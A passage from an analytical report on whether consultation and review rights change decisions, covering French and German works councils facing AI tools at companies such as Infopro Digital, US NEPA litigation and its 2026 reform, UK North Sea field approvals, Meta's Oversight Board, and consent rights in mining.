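SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) gives the employee representatives' account of the consultation. In late August the company disabled ChatGPT and an internal tool called Digi. The representatives considered this a minimal reading of the order, which covered every generative AI tool. The consultation began in late September. An expert firm spent two months on it and concluded that the company's plan was incomplete and that employees lacked information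 and training. Both councils gave negative opinions. Management refused the AI charter and the regular consultations during the rollout that they had asked for, but it promised a training plan. It reopened the two tools in early December.

By the representatives' account, the order kept two tools offline for a little over three months and led to a promise of training. The training might count as a real constraint if Infopro would not have offered it otherwise. The representatives have some reason to play down what management conceded, but they are unlikely to have overlooked a charter or a redesigned tool if management had agreed to one.

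Flichy Grangé does not name the company in the May 2026 appeal, but the facts suggest it was Infopro. If so, the consultation had ended five months before the higher court confirmed that it was necessary.

Consultation in the autumn did not prevent job cuts at Infopro the following spring. On May 4, 2026, the company announced that it would eliminate all 19 permanent sub-editor posts at its 26 titles. Sub-editors check, correct and lay out articles. The company planned to create five posts for editors who would work with AI. The representatives pointed out in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026) that management justified the cuts by citing a "technological transformation," after denying for months that AI was a new technology.

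Infopro's management first demonstrated the software to employee representatives after opening the layoff procedure, according to Bouvines (2026) in *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage*. A union delegate who attended said that the software's "fact-checking" consisted of highlighting facts in the text, and that its rewrite made the article longer.

Gisi's council went back to court in July, this time over risks to employees' health and safety. It argued that the company had not measured the sub-editors' workload, tested the software under real conditions or considered how the magazines differed. Management had acknowledged that people would need to check the AI's work, so the council could argue that the remaining journalists would have extra work. In September the court in Créteil suspended the reorganization and the dismissal of eight sub-editors. It ordered Infopro to test the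 software in real working conditions and produce trial issues, to establish which of the sub-editors' tasks the software could do. The penalty for disobedience was €8,000 a day for three months (Paquette, 2026, *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*), which comes to more than €700,000.

Infopro only had to listen to comply with the 2025 order, but this one requires evidence about whether the software can do the work, and that evidence could undermine the case for the layoffs. The order is still a suspension, however, and Infopro may be able to resume its plan if the tests go well. In October, Monnier (2026) wrote in *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction* that the courts had sided with the employees so far.

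### Agreement and consultation in Germany

German works councils have a stronger right over monitoring technology than over other technology. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement or a conciliation committee's decision for devices designed to monitor employees. The Federal Labor Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of," so software that records who did what and when can fall under the rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone.

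Section 90 covers planning more generally. The employer must tell the council in good time about planned equipment and working methods, which since 2021 have expressly included the use of AI. The employer must also discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan, but if they disagree, the employer decides.

In the call center example, a French employer could introduce call scoring after hearing the council's objections, but a German employer would have to reach an agreement or persuade the conciliation committee. The agreement or the committee's decision could be a compromise that allowed the software but barred supervisors from using the scores in discipline.

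The German council loses its advantage when a tool gives the employer no information about individuals. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labor Court refused to stop a company from letting its employees use ChatGPT. They used it in a browser through their own accounts, and the company could not see their activity, so the court found no monitoring that required the council's agreement. The Paris Court of Appeal, by contrast, suspended tools at a company that had regulated ChatGPT through an internal policy. The French right to consultation is weaker because the employer keeps the final say, but it also covers AI that changes people's work without monitoring them.

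### Evidence from larger numbers of companies

Economists studying codetermination, the right of workers to take part in company decisions, have mostly looked at pay, employment and investment. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed this research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found that most estimated effects on workers and firms were zero or slightly positive. They also examined national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effects on countries' economic performance or the quality of labor relations. One explanation they offer is that the laws give workers little authority.

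In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) studied one such law, which from 1991 required Finnish companies with at least 150 employees to give workers representation on their boards or in management. They compared how outcomes changed at companies above and below the threshold (difference-in-differences). The law did not reduce the number of workers who quit, and it improved job security, health and pay slightly at most. Companies became slightly more productive and used somewhat more capital per worker. Interviews and surveys suggested that representation helped workers and employers share information but did little to increase workers' power. A later extension of representation on the shop floor had similarly small effects.

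These results make it unlikely that a right to be heard transforms most workplaces, but they are weaker evidence about its effect on individual tools. If a council kept call scores out of disciplinary hearings, wages and staff turnover might not change. Most of the evidence also concerns permanent representation, not a court's power to stop a project.

Research on whether worker representation slows technology adoption has produced mixed results. Using a 2016 survey of German workplaces, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that those with a works council had less digital technology on average, but that councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils distinguish between tools that relieve employees and tools that threaten them. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) analyzed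 more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots.

Both studies adjust for differences between workplaces, but companies with councils may still differ in ways the surveys missed, such as the quality of their management. The surveys also predate the spread of generative AI. They record only whether a company uses a technology, so a call-scoring system that supervisors are allowed to use only for training would count the same as one they use to fire people.

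## Has environmental impact assessment changed what gets built?

French judges can suspend a company's software until it has consulted its works council. For more than fifty years, American judges used a similar power against dams, highways and pipelines that federal agencies had approved without an adequate environmental review. Congress took most of that power away on December 3, 2026. The reviews have changed the design of some projects and delayed many others, but there is much less evidence that they have led agencies to refuse projects they would otherwise have approved.

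### From application to lawsuit

NEPA requires federal agencies to study "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" (quoted from the statute in the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*). These actions include building a dam and giving a private company a permit to build one. A warehouse that needs no federal permit, land or money needs no review. Most federal decisions don't need a detailed review either, because agencies can exempt types of action that normally do little harm, such as repaving a road. If an agency is unsure whether a project's effects are significant enough to require a full impact statement, it can write a short assessment first.

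A dispute over a Utah railway, which later reached the Supreme Court, illustrates the other steps. A group of counties wanted an 88-mile line to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. They needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. Such an agency begins with scoping, when it announces the review and asks which effects and alternatives to study. Residents can propose another route, but the agency decides whether that route is reasonable enough to examine.

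The agency then writes a draft statement. The Board published one for the railway, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. Its final statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. Federal regulations at the time required agencies to respond to comments, but a response could explain why a comment called for no change. When an agency announced its decision, it had to identify the alternative that would do the least environmental harm, but it could choose a different one. The Board approved the railway in 2021 because it judged that the benefits outweighed the environmental damage.

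The public could comment during scoping and again after the draft, but the Board did not have to do what anyone asked. Opponents who thought the Board had left something out could sue, as environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, did, but they could not ask the court to decide whether the railway was a good idea.

Some of these steps are no longer required everywhere. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations on April 11, 2025, after agencies and courts had applied them for nearly five decades. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some, including the Interior Department, have made publishing a draft for comment optional. The new law requires all agencies to rewrite their procedures again by June 1, 2027.

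### How NEPA became a purely procedural law

The first major ruling left judges some room to reject an agency's decision as well as the study behind it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had told its licensing boards they could ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them at a hearing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the commission had to weigh environmental harm on its own initiative. The court said judges could overturn a decision if the agency had skipped this step, and perhaps if it had clearly given the environment too little weight.

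In 1980, the Supreme Court made it nearly impossible for judges to block a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) because an agency had given the environment too little weight. The case was *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen*. The federal housing department had approved low-income housing on a site in Manhattan. It had considered other sites, but moving the project would have delayed it by two years or more. An appeals court ruled that the department should not have let the delay outweigh environmental concerns. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the department had considered the environmental consequences, and NEPA did not let judges decide how much weight the department should give them.

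In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the agency had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not need a complete plan for doing so. After completing the required study, the agency could have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to disappear.

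The Tellico Dam shows that a substantive standard can block a project that an impact statement requirement only delays. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency that Selznick studied, began building the dam in the 1960s. A judge halted the work in 1972 because the Authority had not written an adequate impact statement. It wrote one, and construction resumed in late 1973. Opponents then sued under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardize a protected species, because the dam would destroy the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. In 1978 the Supreme Court barred the Authority from finishing the dam, which was nearly complete. More study could not cure this violation, so the dam's supporters had to seek an exemption from Congress, which granted it in 1979.

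The Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, made it harder to win even a procedural claim. The appeals court had faulted the Board for not fully studying the oil drilling the railway would encourage in Utah and the refining that would follow elsewhere. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in May 2025 that the Board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time and place. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that the majority told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of their statements and called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock."

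Three of the eight justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They said the Board had no authority to reject the railway over what other companies might do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision. Under this reasoning, courts could still require such a study from an agency that had the authority to act on it.

The Court added that an agency's approval can stand while the agency corrects a mistake in its study (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*). Lawyer Sean Marotta predicted that more projects would go ahead even where courts found errors (Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*). Congress required that outcome eighteen months later.

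### What courts can no longer do

Under the new Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a court that finds a flawed NEPA review can only send it back for correction, and the project may proceed in the meantime, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A judge also cannot halt a project at the start of a lawsuit solely because a NEPA violation is likely. Opponents have 150 days to sue, down from as long as six years. They must allege direct harm and must have raised the issue during the public comment period.

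The limit on what courts can order matters most. Opponents of a project have bargaining power because a judge might halt it, and in lawsuits based only on NEPA, a judge no longer can. In a memo, Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, was not very worried about the 150-day deadline for suing, since groups that have followed a review know quickly whether they want to sue. But Bookbinder predicted that agencies would put minimal effort into studies if flaws in them could no longer stop a project. In a second memo, on the amended bill, Bookbinder (2026) imagined a two-page statement finding that a coal plant in a residential neighborhood would have no significant effects. The most a court could do about such a statement is tell the agency to do more work.

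The amended bill also let agencies disregard research published after they announced a review. In a two-year review, an agency could ignore a relevant study published in the second month, even if a resident submitted it before the comment deadline.

The rule on comments may make them longer, though the law's sponsors wanted faster reviews. Previously, one group could sue over a problem that another had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to respond. Now each group has to raise every issue it might want to litigate. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, the rule does not affect projects whose comment periods took place before the law.

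Supporters of the bill think critics exaggerate the damage. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that backed it, commissioned an analysis from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm concluded that courts keep most of their powers under the substantive laws that govern federal permits. A company that wants to fill a wetland, for example, still needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, which has its own standards. The firm expects agencies to keep using NEPA studies to defend such permits. This is a good reason to doubt that the studies will shrink to two pages, except where no other law protects what the project threatens and opponents have only the study to rely on.

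Another part of the law makes it harder for agencies to revoke or change permits they have issued. Bookbinder argued that this would presumably stop an agency from changing a permit after a court had made the agency correct its review. If so, the agency could discover serious harm and be unable to act on it. Arnold & Porter reads the restriction more narrowly, partly because it exempts court orders and actions agencies take under applicable laws or regulations. Courts have not yet had time to decide which reading is right.

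Bookbinder also conceded that, even before the new law, courts had become much more reluctant to cancel permits over inadequate reviews, because the agency would probably reach the same decision again, later and at greater expense. Congress may therefore have removed a power that seldom changed the final decision. But the possibility of a halt still gave developers a reason to negotiate, and most no longer have that reason if NEPA is the only law their opponents can use.

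### Evidence from projects and lawsuits

Researchers have found it difficult to establish what environmental impact assessment achieves. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa wrote in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?* (2019) that there was "scant evidence" of its environmental, social or economic impacts, despite its use worldwide. A 2007 review by Stephen Jay and colleagues in *Environmental Impact Assessment Review* concluded from earlier studies that assessments had a relatively weak influence on planning decisions.

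Comparing the draft statement with the final one gives only partial evidence of an effect. If the draft routes a road through a marsh and the final version routes it around the marsh, the comments may have prompted the change, but the agency might have made it anyway to save money. The comparison also misses any changes that engineers made before the draft. And because the final statement is still a plan, somebody has to visit the site years later to see whether the agency built what it described.

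Comparing projects that had a full review with projects that did not is also difficult, because agencies write impact statements for the projects they expect to do the most damage. Reviewed projects could turn out more harmful on average even if every review helped.

Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of solar and wind projects that had completed full impact statements. Opponents took nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects to court. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. Lawsuits probably did not cause all of that 15-month difference, because opponents are more likely to sue over large or badly sited projects, which would take longer anyway.

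The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, and litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years, according to Joule Post. The 3.9-year average is much higher than 15 months partly because it leaves out disputes that ended before reaching an appeals court. It would also overstate the delay for any developer who kept building during the lawsuit.

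Agencies seem to defend their longest studies especially well in court. They won every case involving a full impact statement in the survey published in the National Association of Environmental Professionals' *NEPA Annual Report 2019*, perhaps because they write these statements with a judge in mind. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence about the environment, since an agency may win whether it fixed a problem or only described it at length.

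The studies also take time. The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years. Congress had already tried to shorten reviews in 2023 by setting a two-year deadline for impact statements and limiting most of them to 150 pages. But developers also wait for grid connections. The median project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Joule Post cites. A developer who waits that long for the grid may gain little from a faster environmental review if the two run at the same time.

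These numbers show that American reviews bring litigation and delay. We can learn little from them about how many marshes or deer herds survived because of a review, which people who want environmental protection need to know.

### California's duty to reduce harm

California's Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires the same kind of study, but it also gives public agencies a duty to "avoid or substantially lessen" a project's significant environmental impacts where feasible, as the San Juan Watershed Project's *Final EIR* explains. Suppose a new road would destroy a wetland, and the builder could restore another wetland nearby for $2 million. Under NEPA, a federal agency can describe the restoration in its impact statement and decline to pay for it. A California agency has to require the restoration or find, with evidence, that it is not feasible.

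If no feasible measure would reduce the harm enough, the agency can still approve the road by declaring that its benefits outweigh the damage. The agency also makes the first judgment of what is feasible and may consider cost. California's rule is therefore weaker than the Endangered Species Act was in the Tellico case, but it does not let agencies discuss a remedy and then ignore it, as they could in *Robertson*.

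This rule seems likely to change more projects than NEPA does. Researchers could test this by tracking similar road projects in California and a neighboring state for several years and counting the wetlands that remain. They would have to account for California's other environmental laws, which might protect the same wetlands. The wording of the act cannot show whether the rule changes projects. Counting the mitigation measures in California's reports would not show this either, because agencies may list measures that builders had already planned.

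The California Environmental Quality Act has given opponents of projects more to sue over. It covers private projects that need a discretionary permit from a city or county, including many apartment buildings. In 2023, a state appeals court faulted the University of California's review of a plan to house about 1,100 students at People's Park in Berkeley, partly because the university had not assessed the noise that students might make. The legislature then changed the law so that noise from residents would not count as an environmental effect of housing, and the state's supreme court ruled for the university in 2024. In 2025, the legislature exempted most new housing in built-up urban areas from the act.

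In the noise dispute, the appeals court found that the study was incomplete, the same kind of flaw opponents look for under NEPA. The strength of California's duty to mitigate serious harm had little to do with the dispute. A legislature could keep that duty and still narrow the range of effects an agency has to study, as California did for noise.

### Finch, Jackdaw and Rosebank

One British assessment case can be followed from a courtroom to an operating gas field. It began with a much smaller project, an oil site at Horse Hill in Surrey, where the county council approved about twenty years of production in 2019. The developer's environmental assessment counted about 140,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the site itself but left out the roughly 10 million tonnes that burning the oil would release, some 70 times as much.

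Sarah Finch, a resident, challenged the approval on behalf of local campaigners. In June 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that the council had acted unlawfully. The majority reasoned that if a company extracts oil, somebody will inevitably burn it, so the emissions were an effect of the project. The dissenting judges thought that emissions from burning fuel elsewhere were a matter for national policy and did not belong in a county's decision about a drilling site. The council could approve the wells again once it had considered the full emissions.

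Less than a year later, the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view of the oil that would travel on the Utah railway. The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what a study is for. The British majority wanted officials and the public to know the wells' full effect on the climate before anyone approved them, while the American majority wanted agencies to be able to stop studying at some point and make a decision.

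The *Finch* ruling immediately threatened two much larger projects in the North Sea. The Conservative government had approved the Jackdaw gas field in June 2022 and the Rosebank oil field in September 2023, and Greenpeace had challenged both approvals (Hamid (2026), in *Jackdaw and Rosebank*). In January 2025, a Scottish court ruled both unlawful because they had not taken account of the emissions from burning the fuel. It let the developers continue work on the fields but barred them from extracting oil or gas until the government had decided again. The developers then had to submit new applications that included those emissions.

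On October 21, 2026, the Labour government approved Jackdaw. Energy prices had surged during the Iran war, and the energy minister, Miatta Fahnbulleh, expected the field to supply gas by the end of that month, according to Reuters' *UK Approves Long-delayed Jackdaw Gas Field on Energy Security Grounds* (2026). To deliver gas within ten days, the field must already have been built, so the government received the full emissions figures after most of the money had been spent, when the only remaining question was whether to use the equipment. Refusing permission then would have been much harder than in 2022.

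The government had already approved both fields, so this case offers an unusually good estimate of what would have happened without the assessment. Jackdaw was approved again, four years after its first approval. The court order delayed its gas by at most 21 months, and by less if the field was not ready to produce in January 2025. The larger assessment did make the government defend the field's full emissions in public. Fahnbulleh said that Jackdaw was compatible with the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, and the Green Party called the approval "climate vandalism." On the same day, the government announced a £2 billion fund to put oil and gas revenues into cleaner energy. The fund may have been meant to soften criticism of the decision, but the assessment rules did not require it.

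Rosebank might end differently. Fahnbulleh had not yet decided on the oil field when she approved Jackdaw, but she said that Jackdaw's gas would heat British homes, while Rosebank would mainly produce oil for export. If the government refuses Rosebank, the lawsuits will have helped to stop a field that officials had already approved. But the new emissions figures might not be the main reason for the refusal. When the court canceled the first approval, it also passed the decision to a different government, which had promised voters less drilling. In Jackdaw's case the delay favored approval, because the decision came during a wartime energy shortage.

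### Paperwork and obstruction

Some critics of environmental assessment say that it produces enormous reports and stops nothing, while others say that it delays useful projects for years. These complaints seem incompatible, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building Energy Dominance A Near Term Permitting Agenda* (2026) combines them, arguing that American projects are too slow and the environmental benefits too few to justify the process.

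Lawsuits over environmental reviews can stop few energy projects and still cause long delays. Suppose opponents challenge 100 projects. If agencies win at the rate that the Breakthrough Institute found, 71 approvals survive. Suppose the agencies then redo the other 29 reviews and approve 26 of those projects again. That leaves 97 projects approved, so environmentalists can fairly say that the lawsuits stopped almost nothing. But if each dispute lasts 3.9 years, developers can also fairly complain about spending a combined 390 years in litigation.

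The three projects that failed are not necessarily the most harmful. A state highway department can wait four years for a court to rule, while a small solar company may lose its financing or its contract to sell electricity in that time. Because courts judge the quality of the study, a careless study of a harmless solar farm is more vulnerable in court than a thorough study of a destructive mine.

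Both complaints leave out projects that agencies or developers improved in advance to avoid a lawsuit. These appear in the statistics only as unchallenged projects. NEPA's defenders often argue that most of its benefits come from such improvements. They could be right, but the argument is hard to check, and they could make the same argument even if the benefits were small.

Renewables developers, oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, lobbied for the 2026 law, while many environmental groups and several tribal groups opposed it (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). C2ES Action expects the law to reduce carbon emissions by making clean energy easier to build. Bookbinder replied that in the middle scenario of the analysis the sponsors relied on, the reduction was only 3 percent of the power sector's annual emissions in 2040. That is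 a modest gain to weigh against weaker enforcement of NEPA in all other reviews, including those of mines, highways and oil projects.

Researchers could also use the law to find out why agencies changed their projects in the past. Agencies still have to write impact statements, but NEPA alone no longer gives a judge the power to halt construction. If agencies keep moving roads away from marshes, the information in the studies, or the specialists who write them, probably mattered more than the courts. If they stop, the threat of a halt was much of the reason they made such changes. Researchers will have to look at projects that opponents cannot challenge under another environmental law, and account for agencies rewriting their procedures at the same time.

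## What has changed when companies consult users and communities?

Congress requires a US agency to hear from the public about a dam, but a company that consults its users usually writes the rules itself. Those rules can look generous. From 2009 to 2012, for example, Facebook let its users vote on its policies and promised to follow the result if enough of them took part.

### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users thought the new wording gave it permanent rights over their photos and posts. After protests, the company withdrew the change and offered users votes on future changes. A vote would bind Facebook only if at least 30 percent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

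In the first vote, that April, users chose between the old policy documents and new ones that Facebook had drafted. Turnout was 0.32 percent, and about three quarters of the voters preferred the new documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The result would have been binding if 60 million users had voted. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that more than 600,000 voted and that Facebook said it would adopt the new documents anyway.

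Facebook also said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. But the threshold was still 30 percent when users voted two more times in 2012, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and *Our Site Governance Vote* by Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president.

| Vote | People who voted | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Voters' choice | What Facebook adopted |
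|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | New documents (about 75%) | New documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | Old documents (87%) | New documents |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | Old documents (88%) | New documents |

Facebook waived its turnout threshold the one time voters agreed with the company and applied it both times they disagreed. The December 2012 vote would have bound the company only if users had cast about 450 times as many votes as they did. That total is more than twice the number of Americans who voted for president that year.

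There is a good argument for requiring some minimum turnout. If 0.05 percent had been enough, the December vote would have bound Facebook, and fewer than 700,000 people, who probably cared unusually strongly about privacy, would have decided for a billion. But a company can find out what its users want by asking a random sample instead of holding a mass vote. Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried something close to this in 2022, when it brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, though it kept the decision for itself.

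In December 2012, Facebook users voted against a set of changes that included abolishing such votes. More than 20,000 comments on the proposal had triggered the ballot, according to The Daily Dot. Facebook kept the comment process and offered users other channels, such as asking questions of its chief privacy officer. Schrage wrote that comments, along with discussions with regulators, had led to revisions, including clearer wording on how Facebook would share data with its affiliates. The consultation therefore probably changed some of the wording, but it is hard to know how much of it Facebook would have changed for the regulators alone.

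Before Facebook's first vote ended, researchers had called it "democracy theatre." They thought the company wanted to use "the appearance of democracy and user involvement to ward off future criticism." The record from 2012 fits that view but can't prove what Facebook intended in 2009, when it may have expected far more people to vote.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta later gave outsiders real power over a much smaller question, whether a particular post stays up. Its Oversight Board, a group of experts from around the world, took its first cases in 2020. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. The Board's ruling binds Meta unless following it could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations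 publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

The Oversight Board's binding decisions directly affect few people. Users and Meta submitted 558,235 cases in 2024, and the Board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 submissions. Its recommendations can affect billions of users, but Meta decides whether to follow them.

Staff at the Oversight Board, supervised by a committee of Board members, track what happens to its recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) has the most recent full breakdown.

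| Status on August 18, 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it did this, or already does, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, ignored or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

*Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues) defines the labels used to track whether Meta has carried out the Board's recommendations. A recommendation counts as fully implemented only if Meta has published information that lets the Board confirm the change. "Partial" means that Meta did a central part of what the Board asked but may have left out something important. "Progress" requires only that Meta has committed to the change, so a recommendation can stay in that category for years.

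These definitions matter because the headline figures are much higher. The Oversight Board wrote in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta had implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations. The annual report gave 74 percent, but that share also counted recommendations that were in progress or that Meta described as existing work. On the Board's own evidence, Meta had fully or partly carried out 34 percent. Without those still in progress, the share is 47 percent, up from 41 percent in December 2023.

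Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) gives Meta's separate count, which covers the 326 recommendations the company had answered by the end of 2025. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "complete" in that count can mean that Meta did only part of what the Board asked. For example, the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, quick access to its replacement. The Board would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of former users and showed that at least 75 percent had received access within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete.

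Some recommendations changed what millions of people saw. Since early 2025, many users who break a less serious rule for the first time can avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started one in three months. Meta also began to label AI-generated content in 2024, as the Board had advised. It might have done this anyway, since TikTok and YouTube introduced similar labels around the same time.

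The clearest change concerns *shaheed*, an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr." Meta had removed posts that used it to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word accounted for more removals than any other. Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice and then largely dropped the ban. The Board's data team found that the number of daily posts containing the word and receiving more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. War in the Middle East could explain part of the rise. Meta may also have already wanted to change the rule, since it had asked for the advice.

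The Board has had less success when Meta has already decided on a change. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, for instance by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. It also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. The Board responded with 17 recommendations that April, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One asked Meta to identify how the new rules could harm LGBTQIA+ people and to reduce the risks. In June 2026, Meta still listed its response as "assessing feasibility."

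Meta consulted the Oversight Board before expanding Community Notes, a program in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. The Board advised caution in countries with conflict, repression or organized disinformation. In September 2026, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test first, but said that some of those countries had the risk factors it had warned about. It had not yet received the report it had requested on how Meta would decide where to expand next. Meta had also referred to phasing out professional fact-checking, and the Board urged it not to treat Community Notes as a replacement.

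The Board has some protection from Meta. An irrevocable trust holds its money, so Meta cannot respond to a ruling it dislikes by withdrawing funds it has already committed. But Meta has so far committed money only through 2027, and the Board depends on Meta for much of its information. In its five-year report, the Board acknowledged that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like."

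### Consultation and consent in mining

People who live on land where a company wants to mine may have a legal right to be consulted. The main treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1989. It requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples before permitting exploration or mining of state-owned minerals on their lands. The two sides must aim for agreement or consent, but the government can generally go ahead without it. Relocating people normally requires their consent, but a government can override a refusal through a procedure set out in national law.

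The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, goes further in its Performance Standard 7. A borrower must obtain free, prior and informed consent if, for example, its project would relocate Indigenous people from land they traditionally own or use. The standard does not require everyone in the community to agree. It is a condition of the loan, so the lender decides whether to enforce it, and a company that can borrow elsewhere may avoid it. Oxfam found that many mining companies and banks had included consent in their policies, but that turning these commitments into better results for communities "has not been easy."

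Communities in Peru have a legal right to be consulted, but the state decides if the two sides do not agree. Hoetmer writes that Peru signed Convention 169 in 1993 but did not then put it into practice. In 2009, a clash over land and resource laws near the Amazon town of Bagua killed 33 people. After further protests over extractive projects, Congress passed a prior consultation law in 2011. An agreement reached under the law binds both the state and the community.

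Sanborn and Paredes found that by January 2015 the government had not consulted anyone on a decision involving mining interests, so for more than three years consultation under the law could not have stopped or changed any mine. They counted as many as 40 mining concessions with resources beneath land that Indigenous peoples owned or occupied. The dispute was partly over who counted as Indigenous, since many Quechua-speaking farmers in the Andes had not previously described themselves that way.

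Jaskoski, in *Prior Consultation in Latin American Extractives*, found a similar pattern in conflicts in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. State agencies disregarded a project's effects or Indigenous land rights, which let them deny that the affected area overlapped with Indigenous territory. Without that overlap, communities were not consulted. French works councils can similarly miss out on consultation when a judge decides that a new tool will not affect employees enough to require it.

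Peru's government consulted communities about other matters, and it began mining consultations later in 2015. AS/COA, an organization that promotes business and policy ties in the Americas, called the number of consultations in the law's first few years impressive, but found that the quality of participation varied and that some agreements held better than others. We cannot learn how many projects changed by counting consultations, or even agreements. A community might sign an agreement because it won a better route for a road, or because it expected the mine to go ahead regardless and wanted something in return.

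Communities have stopped mines by rejecting them. In 2013, India's Supreme Court ruled that village councils in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha had to consider whether a planned bauxite mine would violate the religious and other rights of the Dongria Kondh people. All 12 councils that voted rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014. The votes influenced the outcome because the court had told the ministry to make its final decision in light of them.

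A refusal can also work without legal force. In 2002, the Peruvian farming town of Tambogrande held its own referendum on an open-pit mine that would have displaced much of the town, and more than 90 percent of voters voted against it. The government did not recognize the result, but the Canadian company behind the project lost its rights the following year after failing to meet financial conditions. Local opposition had made the mine a poor prospect for investors, though the company might have struggled to raise the money anyway.

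These two cases are famous because the mines were not built, so they are weak evidence of how often a refusal succeeds. But in both, communities got an outcome that Peru's law does not guarantee them.

### Voluntary programs with and without inspection

Corporate commitments are easier to measure when companies have to report the results. The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and other matters. One code asked plants to tell their neighbors about hazards and involve them in emergency planning. The program had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

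In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used toxic release figures that federal law required factories to disclose to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations without making the changes the program called for, since the trade association running it did little to distinguish them from members that made those changes.

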